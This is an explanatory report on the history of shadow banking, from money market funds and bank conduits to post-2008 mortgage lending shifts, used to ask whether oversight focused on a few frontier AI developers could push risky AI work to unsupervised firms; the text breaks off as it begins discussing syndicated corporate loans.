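# Shadow banking as a warning for AI oversight: does risky activity move away from the firms regulators watch?

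## What is shadow banking, and what is it supposed to warn AI regulators about?

Shadow banking is bank-like lending and funding by firms that work without a bank's supervision, insured deposits or access to central bank loans. It grew very large in the United States before the financial crisis of 2007–09. Much of it collapsed in that crisis, and governments had to support what remained. Officials now usually call it "nonbank financial intermediation", a term that, used broadly, also covers pension funds and insurers. The episode is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because AI oversight is also forming around a handful of large firms. If close supervision of banks let risk build up in firms that bank supervisors did not oversee, close supervision of the best-known AI developers might let risk build up in firms that AI regulators do not watch.

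### Why banks have supervisors

A bank borrows for short periods and lends for long ones, which economists call maturity transformation. Its depositors can ask for their money back at any time, while its borrowers repay over years. This service is valuable because savers want ready access to their cash and borrowers want time to repay, but it leaves the bank unable to repay all its depositors at once, however good its loans are.

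Suppose a bank holds $10 in cash and $90 in long-term loans, funded by $92 of deposits and $8 of its owners' money. Depositors ask for $40. The bank pays out its cash and has to raise the other $30 quickly by selling loans. Buyers offer only 75 cents on the dollar, so it has to sell $40 of loans. It now has $50 of loans and owes depositors $52. It can no longer repay the remaining depositors in full, even though none of its borrowers has missed a payment. Depositors who see this coming have good reason to withdraw their money first, and the resulting rush is called a run.

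Governments protect banks against runs with public backstops. Deposit insurance guarantees savers' money up to a limit if the bank fails, so they have less reason to rush to withdraw it. The central bank lends the bank cash, with the bank's loans as collateral, so the bank doesn't have to sell them quickly for 75 cents on the dollar.

In return, banks must follow capital rules, which make the owners put in more of their own money. With $12 of the owners' money instead of $8, the bank in the example would have survived the same withdrawal with $2 to spare. Banks must also hold enough cash or easily sold assets, and they must accept prudential supervision, which means continuing official oversight of a firm's safety. This supervision is intensive for the biggest banks. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff exclusively to each of the eight most important bank holding companies,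 according to *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong. Such teams read daily, weekly and monthly reports and meet managers from the board down.

### Banking outside the banks

The standard definition of shadow banking comes from Pozsar, Adrian and colleagues (2010), in *Shadow Banking*, a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They credit the term to Paul McCulley, an investment manager who used it in 2007, and find it "somewhat pejorative". They define shadow banks as intermediaries that carry out maturity, credit and liquidity transformation without explicit access to central bank cash or government guarantees. Credit transformation means issuing a claim that is safer than the loans behind it, usually by arranging for another investor to take the first losses. Liquidity transformation means funding assets that are hard to sell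 with claims that are easy to sell. An ordinary bank does all of this itself, while shadow banks split the work among a chain of specialists, from lenders to investors such as money market funds, whose shares savers treated much like bank deposits.

This definition depends on what a firm does and who stands behind it, not on what the firm is called. Pozsar and colleagues classify instruments rather than institutions as "shadow" or "traditional", because insured banks owned many of the securities in question and supported others with credit lines. Finance Watch (2025), a European advocacy group, goes further. It calls the official term "non-bank" a misnomer, since banks play a central role in most of these activities, and it attributes the sector's growth mainly to banks' own efforts to reduce the capital that regulators require of them. If that is right, outsiders taking business from banks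 explain at most part of the growth.

A shadow bank can suffer a run even if it has no depositors. Many shadow banks borrow through repurchase agreements, or repos, which are short loans secured on bonds or similar assets. The economist Gustavo Pessoa describes such a run in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Regulatory Perimeter Problem in Market-Based Finance*. Lenders decline to renew their loans or demand more collateral, the borrower sells assets to raise cash, and the sales push down prices for everyone else who holds the same assets. Regulators find this kind of run harder to see while it is happening because no depositors queue outside a bank. Before 2007, investors thought the system was safe because private firms had guaranteed much of it. Once investors doubted the guarantors, they pulled out their money, and Pozsar and colleagues find that the run stopped only when governments replaced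 the private guarantees with public ones.

Pozsar and colleagues put the liabilities of US shadow banks at nearly $22 trillion in June 2007, against about $14 trillion for traditional banks. The shadow banking figure is gross, counting the same money more than once as it passes along the chain, so it overstates how much credit reached borrowers. Noonan, in *Shadow banks cross US$250 tril mark as watchdog warns on data*, reported in December 2025 that the sector's worldwide assets had passed $250 trillion. That total uses the broad official definition, so it is a poor measure of run-prone, bank-like activity.

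### The perimeter, and what happens at it

Lawyers call the line around the banks the regulatory perimeter. Di Lucido, Tabor and Zhang (2023), in *Fenceposts Without a Fence*, define it for US banking by the rights that come with a bank's legal status, such as the right to do banking business, and the conditions attached to those rights. Firms outside the perimeter must obey other laws but don't have that combination of rights and conditions. Over two centuries of American history, they find a recurring pattern, though they don't call it inevitable. Outsiders begin to offer bank-like services while avoiding most of a bank's obligations. Banks respond by lobbying, or with new products and partnerships of their own. Eventually a scandal or crisis prompts lawmakers to extend the perimeter.

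The best-known explanation of this pressure is the "boundary problem", which the British economist Charles Goodhart described in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (2008). Goodhart argues that effective rules stop banks from doing something profitable or make it more expensive. Returns in the regulated sector then fall relative to returns on close substitutes outside it, so business moves to the substitutes.

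Goodhart gives a longer account in an appendix to *The fundamental principles of financial regulation*, a report written with other economists during the crisis. Regulated firms lose business to unregulated ones, but they also open connected operations outside the regulated sector, as commercial banks did with off-balance-sheet funding vehicles in the 2000s. In a panic, creditors move their money back from unprotected firms to protected ones, and the unprotected firms have to sell assets at whatever price they can get. Regulators also have less information about firms outside the regulated sector, and where supervision starts at a certain size, activity tends to cluster just below it.

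Britain had an earlier, smaller crisis of this kind in 1973–74. "Fringe banks" outside the official controls were doing much of the country's property lending, and they failed when the property market collapsed. The Bank of England organised a rescue of the sounder ones, and the Banking Act of 1979 then extended regulation to all banks. According to the appendix, the constraints that had pushed property lending to the fringe banks were only partly regulatory.

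How strongly a rule pushes activity out of regulated firms depends on the rule. Some rules raise regulated firms' profits, because customers trust a supervised product more or because the rules keep competitors out. Where the unregulated substitutes are poor, not much activity will move, and Goodhart advises drawing the regulatory boundary at such a point if one exists. Pozsar and colleagues forecast the effect Goodhart describes. The New York Fed's *Assessing the Shadow Banking System* (2013), which announced a revised version of their work, repeated their forecast that tougher standards for banks were "likely to increase the returns to shadow banking activity".

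Goodhart still saw a purpose in regulation, and he had no objection in principle to a perimeter around a few firms. His conclusion is milder than the warning people might take from him. In his account, bank rules are meant to keep the key institutions from overstretching themselves, not to stop every risky loan by anybody. When foreign banks financed Canary Wharf, a huge London office development, British bank regulators were relieved. Goodhart would closely supervise only those funds and dealers whose failure could wreck an important market, and would let the others escape supervision by staying small. He thought that "all to the good", provided the small ones could fail without a public rescue.

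*Border problems* (Goodhart and Lastra, 2010) later added the complication that the border between states with different laws is also porous, like the one between regulated and unregulated firms.

### From banks to AI developers

AI oversight also has a perimeter, which lawmakers have mostly drawn with numerical thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that narrows regulators' attention to a smaller set of entities by giving more scrutiny to those above a fixed value of some quantity. The usual quantity is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set it at 10<sup>26</sup>.

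In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating AI companies instead of models. Their sample wording covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development, and they count five to ten US firms building the most capable systems. They cite finance as a precedent because financial products, like AI models, change too fast for product-by-product rules.

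Very few people have explicitly compared this arrangement to shadow banking. The clearest published comparison is *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*, a July 2026 post on Oxford University's law blog by Philipp Paech, who teaches financial law at the London School of Economics. Paech recalls a shadow-banking sector of some $60 trillion that operated almost entirely out of regulators' sight. He compares it to algorithmic systems whose workings supervisors see late, in part or not at all. He concludes that regulators should make sure in advance that they can see such systems, through reporting duties and disclosure standards. He does not argue that rules on leading AI developers will push risky work to obscure ones. He comes closest when he remarks that uneven laws across countries encourage firms to choose the lightest, which is the problem Goodhart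 and Lastra describe at the border between states.

Paech's post summarises *Regulatory governance of the digital economy*, a working paper by Paech and Cohen for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Using case studies from the 2008 crisis and from digital finance, they identify six challenges common to finance and the digital economy, including supervisors who know less than the firms they supervise, systemic risk that nobody recognises in time, and weak international co-ordination. They conclude that governing the digital transformation will need resources on the scale of the post-crisis reforms. They draw general lessons from financial regulation and apply them to the digital economy as a whole.

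Most other ideas borrowed from financial regulation concern how supervision is organised. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body for frontier AI in July 2026. Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, explain that the proposed body is modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American brokers under a government agency. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, also wants the industry to write binding rules under official oversight, and another design published by Lawfare would bind every frontier developer. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, adapts post-crisis bank rules and worries that strict ones could push work underground as "shadow AI", but does not mention shadow banking. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, raised a related concern about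 smaller models when he vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, but he did not draw on banking to make the point.

The LessWrong essay on continuous supervision recommends bank-style supervision for the three to six US companies it places at the frontier. It concedes that the number may grow, because AI capabilities have tended to become cheaper to reproduce. Falling costs would enlarge the group outside supervision whatever the rules said, so this concession does not go as far as Goodhart's argument, in which the rules themselves push activity out.

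So the full warning has no single author. Written out, it needs five premises:

1. AI oversight centres on a few named firms.
2. Other developers can do the same risky work outside that oversight.
3. The rules push the work to them, by making it slower or more expensive for the firms inside.
4. The work is more dangerous there than it would have been inside.
5. AI resembles finance closely enough in these respects for the history of banking to count as evidence.

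Premises 2 and 3 are easy to confuse, but they call for different remedies. Migration is activity moving outside the regulatory perimeter because the rules are lighter there. Diffusion is the spread of a capability to more developers because it has become cheaper or easier, whatever the rules. The two can look identical because both result in risky work at firms nobody was watching. But lighter rules for the leading developers could draw migrated work back, while they would have no effect on diffusion. Establishing only premise 2 gives a reason to widen oversight, but no reason to blame the existing rules.

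Premise 4 also needs its own evidence, because work can leave the supervised firms without doing much harm, which is roughly how British regulators felt about Canary Wharf. Goodhart accepted unsupervised firms on the condition that they were kept small enough to fail safely. A small hedge fund can usually fail safely, but whether a small AI developer can depends on what its models can do, and the company's size may be a poor guide to that.

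## How did bank-like activity grow outside bank supervision before 2008?

American savings began moving out of banks because of limits on the interest banks could pay. The Banking Act of 1933 banned interest on demand deposits, which customers can withdraw at any time, and required the Federal Reserve to cap the interest that banks paid on savings. The resulting rule was Regulation Q. Its supporters believed that banks in the 1920s had competed too hard for deposits and had then bought risky assets to cover the cost, according to *Interest Rate Controls (Regulation Q)* (2025), an essay on the Federal Reserve's history website.

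For thirty years the cap on deposit rates hardly mattered. In 1936 banks could pay up to 2.5% on savings deposits, while Treasury bills, the government's short-term debt, paid less than 0.25%. By 1966 the bills paid nearly 5%. The Fed often raised the cap, but as inflation pushed up interest rates in the 1970s, market rates repeatedly rose above it, and savers who stayed with their bank earned less than the market rate. Banks that couldn't pay them more interest offered free toasters and umbrellas instead. *Deposit Interest Rate Ceilings as Credit Supply Shifters* (Koch, 2015) used records of individual banks from 1959 onwards and found that their lending growth fell sharply whenever the cap held deposit rates below market rates.

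### Money market funds

Money market funds gave savers a way round the cap on deposit interest. These funds buy short-term debt, such as Treasury bills and commercial paper (IOUs that companies sell to investors), and pass on the interest minus a fee. The cap did not apply to them because they were not banks and their customers owned shares instead of deposits. Yet the shares worked much like deposits. Customers could cash them in at any time for a steady $1 each, and from 1974 some could write cheques on them. Federal Reserve History's *Money Market Mutual Funds* (2025) dates the first fund to 1972 and counts 36 funds in 1975, 90 in 1980 and 649 in 1990.

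The steady $1 share price depended on rounding. Suppose a fund has 100 shares and, after a small loss, $99.60 of assets. Each share is worth 99.6 cents, which the fund rounds up to $1. Holders of 50 shares now cash them in and collect $50. The other 50 shares have only $49.60 behind them, or 99.2 cents each, which the fund can no longer round up to $1, so it has "broken the buck". The remaining holders bear the whole loss, so even a slight loss gives everyone a reason to leave first. Unlike these funds, a bank in the same position would have its owners' capital to absorb the loss and deposit insurance to calm its customers.

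Officials knew about money market funds and chose to leave them outside bank regulation. In 1979 the Justice Department considered whether cheque-writing made the funds illegal banks and decided that the cheque-writing was a formality. Paul Volcker, the Fed's chairman, asked Congress in 1981 to make them hold reserves as banks did, and Congress refused. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment funds, tried in 1977 to restrict the accounting that kept the share price at $1. After strong resistance from the industry, it settled in 1983 for limits on what the funds could buy. So the SEC regulated the funds, but not as banks. Marcia Stigum's 1978 handbook on money markets had already described how a run on a fund could happen.

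Regulation Q explains the start of money market funds better than their later growth. Congress began to phase out the caps on savings deposits in 1980, and from 1982 banks could offer accounts that paid market rates, but the money did not return to them permanently. *The Cross Section of Money Market Fund Risks and Financial Crises* (McCabe, 2010) reports that the funds' assets grew by an average of 13% a year from the end of 1983, reaching $3.58 trillion in September 2008. Part of the old rule survived, since banks could not pay interest on business cheque accounts until 2011, and by 2008 funds aimed at institutional investors held 63% of the industry's assets. Still, the industry became many times larger after most of the restriction had gone, so lifting a rule may not bring back the business that left because of it.

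### How a bank conduit worked

Banks also created their own channel, the conduit, a legally separate company that a bank, its "sponsor", set up and managed. A conduit bought a pool of assets, such as mortgages, car loans or credit card debts, and paid for them by selling asset-backed commercial paper, which was secured on the pool. In *Securitization without risk transfer*, the standard study of conduits, Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013) found that they typically held assets lasting three to five years and funded them with paper lasting 30 days or less, selling new paper to pay off the old. The main buyers were money market funds, so some of the savings that had left the banks were financing bank-sponsored conduits.

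Cautious funds bought the conduit's commercial paper because the sponsoring bank promised to repay them if the conduit could not. A credit guarantee required the bank to pay even if the conduit's assets defaulted, while a liquidity guarantee required it to pay only if they were not in default. The liquidity guarantee was meant to cover a sound conduit that was short of cash for a few weeks, which is much less dangerous for the bank than covering bad debts.

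In practice the two promises covered almost the same losses, because of how the banks defined default. Assets usually counted as in default once their credit rating fell below investment grade or late payments rose above a set level. Ratings and late payments change slowly, while the paper came due within days or weeks. Investors who saw trouble coming could decline to buy new paper, and because the assets did not yet count as in default, the bank had to repay those investors in full and was left owning the bad assets.

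### The capital arithmetic

Regulators required much less capital for liquidity guarantees than for credit guarantees. A bank that kept $100 million of ordinary loans on its own balance sheet needed capital of 8%, or $8 million. It needed the same amount if it gave a credit guarantee to a conduit that held the loans, because regulators considered the risk to be the same. Until 2004, US banks needed no capital for a liquidity guarantee lasting a year or less.

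In July 2004 four federal regulators (the OCC, Federal Reserve Board, FDIC and OTS) changed how much capital banks had to hold against short-term liquidity promises. *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2004) introduced a "conversion factor" of 10% for these promises. A promise covering $100 million then counted as a $10 million loan, so at 8% the bank had to hold $0.8 million in capital.

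| How the bank supported the $100 million pool | Amount counted | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| Kept it on the balance sheet | $100 million | $8 million |
| Conduit with a credit guarantee | $100 million | $8 million |
| Conduit with a liquidity guarantee of more than a year | $50 million | $4 million |
| Conduit with a liquidity guarantee of a year or less, before the 2004 rule | $0 | $0 |
| The same guarantee under the 2004 rule | $10 million | $0.8 million |

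These figures are for assets counted at full weight. Top-rated securities counted at only 20%, so $100 million of them required $1.6 million of capital on the balance sheet and $0.16 million through a conduit. The saving was 90% for both kinds of asset. In practice it was often a little smaller, because most conduits also had a credit guarantee on 5 to 10% of their assets.

The 2004 rule partly tightened requirements on banks, though it is sometimes remembered as a favor to them. Regulators had concluded that liquidity promises exposed banks to bad debts, and they raised the charge on those promises from zero. They had first proposed a conversion factor of 20%, but seven of the 13 comment letters they received objected that this was too high, and one warned that it would put American banks at a disadvantage against foreign banks and non-bank lenders. The regulators largely agreed and cut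 the factor to 10%.

The same rule also made a temporary exemption permanent. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, having hidden debts in similar vehicles, accounting standard-setters required banks to bring many conduits back onto their published balance sheets. Regulators let banks exclude those assets when calculating risk-based capital, but not when calculating the leverage ratio, a cruder test that compares capital with total assets. Most large American banks got around the leverage ratio by restructuring their conduits. They sold an outside investor a note that absorbed a conduit's expected losses, which was enough under the accounting rules to take the conduit off the balance sheet again. By one estimate, these notes equaled about 0.1% of conduit assets. Citibank had about $93 billion of conduit paper, according to Acharya and colleagues, but restructured two large conduits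 and kept less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its balance sheet.

If shareholders wanted a return five percentage points above the safe interest rate, as Acharya and colleagues assume, avoiding an 8% capital requirement saved a bank 0.4% of the pool a year, or $400,000 on $100 million. Few banks disclosed what conduits earned, but Deutsche Bank reported fees of €6 million on commitments of €6.3 billion, or just under 0.1%. On those figures, a conduit backed by full capital would have lost money.

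### Did the capital rules cause the growth?

Acharya and colleagues tested this with Moody's reports on almost every conduit from 2001 to 2009. At the start of 2007, 301 conduits had $1.24 trillion of commercial paper outstanding. Commercial banks sponsored 74% of it, and liquidity guarantees covered 61%.

The market stopped growing in late 2001, when the accounting review began, and started again in late 2004, after the banks got their exemption. Commercial banks' liquidity-guaranteed paper then rose from about $500 billion to about $900 billion by July 2007, while other sponsors' use of such guarantees did not change. This timing fits the idea that the exemption spurred growth, but timing alone is weak evidence because the housing boom happened in the same years.

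Stronger evidence comes from a comparison of 126 large American and European banks. Banks with less equity relative to their total assets, which had the most to gain from saving capital, sponsored more commercial paper with liquidity guarantees. A bank whose equity ratio was one standard deviation above average had about 40% less of this paper than the average bank. Acharya and colleagues found no such pattern for credit guarantees, which gave investors nearly the same protection but saved no capital. If weakly capitalised banks had just liked conduits as investments, the pattern should have appeared for credit guarantees too. Spain and Portugal, where regulators required the same capital for conduit assets as for any other assets, had no bank-sponsored conduits.

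The official capital ratio, which regulators enforced, did not significantly predict conduit use, and this result is less helpful to the paper's argument. The paper's explanation is that conduits made that ratio look higher, so banks using them appeared well capitalised. This is plausible, but it means the test could hardly have produced evidence against the argument.

They conclude only that avoiding capital rules was "an important motive". Demand for short-term paper also mattered. The New York Fed's 2013 summary of the work by Pozsar and his colleagues cites large institutional pools of cash forming outside the banking system. Deposit insurance is capped, so it gives little protection to a company with $500 million to park for a month. Short-term paper backed by a big bank's promise is an obvious alternative. Such investors would have wanted this paper under almost any capital rule, although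 the rule affected who supplied it and how much capital backed it.

### How large the system was

Conduits and money market funds were only part of shadow banking. The pre-crisis estimate of nearly $22 trillion, compared with $14 trillion for traditional banks, also includes repos, other securities built from pooled loans, and the debts of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the well-known government-sponsored mortgage companies.

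In the two channels above, the estimate counts some money more than once. Suppose a conduit buys $100 of mortgage securities and sells $100 of commercial paper to a money market fund, which issues $100 of shares to savers. The securities, the paper and the shares are all shadow banking liabilities, so the total is $300, though homeowners have borrowed only $100. Pozsar and colleagues publish a lower net series to reduce this double counting, but they warn that even this series does not measure how much credit reached borrowers.

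### The run on commercial paper in 2007

By July 2007 asset-backed commercial paper was the largest money market instrument in the United States, at $1.3 trillion compared with about $940 billion for Treasury bills. Some of it financed subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit, and defaults on those loans had been rising all year. On 6 August American Home Mortgage, a lender with its own conduit, filed for bankruptcy, and the conduit used an option to postpone repaying its investors. On 9 August the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could no longer value the mortgage securities they held.

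Within a day, the premium over the Fed's benchmark rate that conduits paid to borrow overnight rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. Investors stopped renewing the conduits' commercial paper, or renewed it only for shorter periods, and by December the amount outstanding had fallen to $833 billion. *Shadow Banking: A Review of the Literature* (Adrian and Ashcraft, 2012) cites research that found runs on more than 100 conduit programmes, a third of the market. Programmes with subprime exposure and weak guarantees suffered most, but investors also ran from some with no obvious fault.

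The investors lost very little. Acharya and colleagues found that 97.5% of the paper held at the start of the run, by value, had not defaulted by the end of 2008. No conduit with a credit or liquidity guarantee defaulted. The sponsors bore the losses instead. No public data show how much the conduits' assets lost, so Acharya and colleagues assumed a loss of between 5% and 15%. That implies losses of $68 billion to $204 billion for the sponsors, roughly three-quarters of it at commercial banks, and $1.7 billion to $5.2 billion for outside investors. These totals depend on the assumed loss rate, but it does not look extreme, since State Street, one of the few banks to publish a figure, lost more than 20% before tax on its conduit assets. The split between sponsors and investors is much more certain because it comes from records of who got their money back.

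Over the three days around 9 August, the share price of a bank whose conduits were as large as its equity also fell about 1.1 percentage points more than that of a similar bank with no conduits.

Money market funds also held a lot of the bad paper. The funds' managers bought it at above-market prices or guaranteed its value, although they had no obligation to. McCabe reports that at least 44 funds received such help in 2007 and none broke the buck (fell below $1 a share). Savers concluded that the funds were safe, and over the following year they added $425 billion to "prime" funds, which lend to private companies and banks.

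Official help at this stage went mostly to banks and securities dealers. The Fed began auctioning loans to banks in December 2007. In March 2008 it opened emergency lending to dealers, which were not banks and could not normally borrow from it.

### The run on money market funds in 2008

Reserve Management, whose founders had created the first money market fund, took advantage of the savers' confidence. Its Primary Fund had long been more cautious than its competitors, but from the summer of 2007 it bought riskier commercial paper, including debt of the investment bank Lehman Brothers. The fund's yield rose, and within a year its assets had more than tripled.

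Lehman went bankrupt on Monday 15 September 2008. The Primary Fund had $62 billion that morning and, according to InvestmentNews' *The Reserve to halt redemptions on funds*, its investors asked for about $60 billion back. It held Lehman debt with a face value of $785 million, about 1.3% of the fund. On Tuesday afternoon Reserve valued that debt at zero and the fund's shares at 97 cents, in a statement quoted by Crane Data, a firm that tracks money market funds. Reserve assumed that investors who had asked for their money before three o'clock that day would receive the full dollar, leaving the whole loss to the others, as in the example of the fund with 100 shares. If everyone had shared the loss, the shares would have been worth almost 99 cents. Reserve then delayed the payments and soon halted them. McCabe noted in September 2010 that it had still not returned all the money.

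Other funds also held Lehman debt. New York Fed economists later counted 28 more that could have broken the buck in 2008, Crane Data reported. Their managers or parent companies could cover the losses, but Reserve could not. Reserve's announcement made investors doubt every other manager's unwritten promise to cover losses. In four weeks they withdrew $450 billion from prime funds, 21% of the total. Institutions withdrew $410 billion of that, while ordinary savers mostly left their money in. Much of the money went into funds that held only government debt. Prime funds cut their lending, and large companies that relied on commercial paper struggled to borrow.

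On 19 September, the Treasury guaranteed the $1 share price of funds that paid a fee. *Account Guarantee Programs*, a Yale study by the New Bagehot Project, finds that the guarantee covered 93% of the industry's assets, more than $3.2 trillion. The Fed lent to banks so they could buy asset-backed paper from the funds, and in October it set up a separate facility to buy new commercial paper from companies. A third scheme, to lend to the funds directly, went unused. The Treasury's guarantee ended a year later, having paid out nothing and earned about $1.2 billion in fees.

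That surplus makes the rescue look cheaper than it was. Four days after Lehman's bankruptcy, the government took on the risk of a $3 trillion industry without having collected premiums or required capital beforehand, and savers learned that it would step in. The Fed had to support the funds again during the run of March 2020.

### Whose risk it was

The ten banks that sponsored the most conduit paper at the start of 2007 all had supervisors, and most were among the largest banks in the world. The conduits therefore do not fit the popular account, in which reckless, unregulated firms brought down a system of prudent banks. Citigroup sponsored $92.7 billion of conduit paper, slightly more than its core capital of $90.9 billion. The Dutch bank ABN Amro sponsored $68.6 billion, more than twice its core capital. The ten also included Bank of America, JP Morgan, HSBC, Deutsche Bank and Barclays.

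Those supervisors knew about the conduits, too. In the 2004 rule, the American regulators described how conduits worked and why a liquidity promise could leave a bank holding bad assets. In a covering letter, *Agencies Issue Final Rule on Capital Requirements for Asset-Backed Commercial Paper Programs* (2004), the FDIC expected no effect on most community banks, because the promises generally came from large ones. But the regulators badly underestimated the risk, concluding that sponsors "generally face limited risk exposure".

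Regulated firms sometimes move their own business outside the rules, as Goodhart noted, and banks did this with conduits. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a covered developer that arranged its own risky work so that it did not count toward the legal threshold. A regulator searching for unfamiliar companies would not find that work, but one with good access to the leading developers might.

Outsiders still mattered, mainly at the start of each run. Mortgage lenders' conduits defaulted on about 15% of their commercial paper, compared with 0.6% for commercial banks' conduits. One of these lenders, American Home, failed three days before the wider panic. Reserve was an independent manager with no bank behind it. American Home and Reserve were both small next to Citigroup, and neither had the money to keep its promises when investors asked to be repaid.

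## Did stricter bank rules after 2008 cause lending to move?

Stricter bank rules caused part of the shift in lending. After the crisis, governments made banks hold more capital and supervised them more strictly, and lenders other than banks grew. In the United States, firms that take no deposits made about 30% of new home loans in 2007 and about 50% in 2015. Goodhart's boundary problem predicts this shift, and Pozsar and his colleagues had forecast it. But the growth alone doesn't show that the rules caused it. Lending could also have moved because the crisis left banks too weak to lend, or because newer lenders offered a better service.

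To isolate the effect of the rules, researchers identify banks that the rules constrained more than others and check whether nonbanks' share of lending grew more where those banks did business. US records are detailed enough to do this for mortgages and for loans to companies.

### Mortgages, county by county

The best-known study, *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2017), counts any mortgage lender that takes no deposits as a shadow bank. Such a lender makes a loan, holds it for about a month and sells it, very often to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. These lenders grew fastest among borrowers with weaker credit. Their share of loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which serve those borrowers, rose from about 45% in 2007 to about 75% in 2015.

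Banks came under four new pressures in this period that most nonbank lenders escaped:

- **Capital.** The average bank raised its main capital ratio from 22% in 2008 to 27% in 2015. A mortgage that a bank keeps uses up capital, so a bank that was building up its capital had a reason to keep fewer mortgages.
- **Servicing rights.** A mortgage servicing right entitles its owner to collect a borrower's payments for a fee. Banks used to count much of the value of these rights as capital. Basel III, the international agreement on bank capital that followed the crisis, restricted this, and the Federal Reserve made the American version final in 2013.
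- **Lawsuits.** Government agencies and investors sued over mortgages from before the crisis. Banks were the targets of 98% of the suits in the data, partly because many of the nonbank lenders from that time had gone bankrupt or sold themselves to banks.
- **A stricter supervisor.** In 2011 the government closed the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency and had overseen two notorious failures, Countrywide and Washington Mutual. Its banks passed to tougher agencies.

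These pressures applied nationwide, so comparing lending before and after would mix their effects with those of everything else that changed. But some banks were more exposed than others, and each bank lends more in some counties than in others. Buchak and colleagues therefore scored each county by averaging its banks' exposure, weighted by how much each had lent there in 2008. Suppose one bank made three-quarters of a county's loans and later raised its capital ratio by 8 points, while a second bank made the rest and raised its ratio by 4. The county's score is 7. A neighbouring county with the two banks' shares reversed would score 5. If the pressure drove lending away from banks, nonbanks should have gained more in the first county.

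They did, on all four measures. The table shows how much more lending shadow banks gained between 2008 and 2015 in a county whose exposure was one standard deviation higher, as a percentage of all mortgage lending in the county in 2008.

| Pressure on local banks | Extra rise in nonbanks' market share | Extra rise in nonbank lending |
|---|---|---|
| Building up capital | 3.4 points | 3.4% |
| Servicing rights | 1.9 points | 1.9% |
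| Lawsuits | 2.0 points | 6.5% |
| Closure of the lenient supervisor | 1.2 points | 5.2% |

For comparison, the nonbank share rose by about 20 points in the average county, and nonbank lending rose by 27%. The table includes a lending column because a market share can rise just because competitors shrink. Nonbanks in the exposed counties lent more and also took a larger share of the remaining market.

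The timing also fits the regulatory changes. In the 20% of counties that depended most on the lenient supervisor's banks, the nonbank share jumped in 2011, when that agency closed. In the 20% most exposed to the servicing rule, it jumped in 2013, when the rule became final. A rival explanation based on local housing markets would have to account for both jumps.

The other two measures are harder to attribute to regulation. A lawsuit over old loans punishes past conduct and would scare a bank away from risky borrowers even if no rule had changed. And banks rebuilt their capital partly because they had lost so much of it. Buchak and colleagues show that counties whose banks lost the most capital between 2006 and 2008 later saw the largest nonbank gains, which they take as support for their case. But a bank with heavy losses would probably have cut its lending under the old rules too.

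### Where the 60% comes from

Comparing counties would not reveal a rule's effect if the rule had raised the nonbank share by the same amount, say 5 points, in every county. To estimate how much of the national growth in that share came from regulation, Buchak and colleagues built a model of the mortgage market.

Borrowers in the model choose among banks, ordinary nonbanks and online ("fintech") lenders such as Quicken Loans. A borrower's satisfaction with a lender is

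satisfaction = −α × interest rate + quality + personal taste,

where α measures how much borrowers care about price, and quality includes convenience. Banks also have a factor γ, which scales their chance of making any given loan. The model sets γ at 1 in 2008, and a lower value means that regulation stops the bank from making some loans it would otherwise have made.

Nobody can observe γ directly, so the researchers inferred it from market shares. Suppose that the typical bank and the typical ordinary nonbank had equal shares of a market in 2008, and that by 2015 the bank's share was only 80% of the nonbank's, though the gap between their interest rates had not changed. The researchers assume that the gap in quality had not changed either. Only regulation is left to explain the difference, so γ must be 0.8, meaning that the rules in effect stopped a fifth of the bank's loans.

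They inferred the effect of technology in a similar way. Online lenders charged similar borrowers in the same area about 0.13 percentage points more than banks did, but still gained customers. In the model, this can only mean that borrowers valued their service more than before.

The researchers then simulated 2008 to 2015 with regulation, online technology, or both held at their 2008 levels. With both held fixed, nonbanks hardly grew. When only regulation changed, they gained about 12 percentage points of market share, and when only technology changed, about 6. The actual gain was about 20 points, so regulation accounts for roughly 60% of it and technology roughly 30%, with the rest unexplained.

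This study is a rare attempt to measure both migration and something close to diffusion, and it found plenty of each. The balance between them varied by type of lender. Technology explained about 90% of the online lenders' growth, so anyone who studied only those firms, the newest and most conspicuous, would have concluded that regulation hardly mattered. Most of the migration went to ordinary mortgage companies with loan officers and paper forms.

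The 60% is less solid than the county results because the model has no direct measure of regulation. Anything that held banks back relative to ordinary nonbanks without showing up in interest rates counts as regulation. If bank executives simply became less willing to make mortgages after 2008, the model would count that as regulation too. Interest rates do little to settle the question. Ordinary nonbanks charged only about 0.03 percentage points less than banks, which Buchak and colleagues treat as evidence that cheaper compliance was not the main cause of the shift. They argue that the rules worked mainly by making banks turn borrowers away, which is plausible because nonbanks grew most among the borrowers whose loans had led to lawsuits. Still, the 60% probably includes some effects that regulation did not cause.

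Government support also helped lending move to nonbanks, which could grow without deposits because Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the FHA backed so many of their loans. By 2015 nearly 80% of online lenders' loans had some form of government guarantee. Without those guarantees, the same pressure on banks might have reduced mortgage lending instead of moving it to nonbanks.

### Company loans, bank by bank

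Large corporate loans allow a tighter comparison because several lenders usually share each one. In these syndicated loans, every lender funds a part on the same terms and can later sell it. In *The Rise of Shadow Banking*, Irani, Iyer and colleagues (2021) used a confidential register in which US regulators record who owns each part each year. They focused on term loans, which the borrower receives in full at the start.

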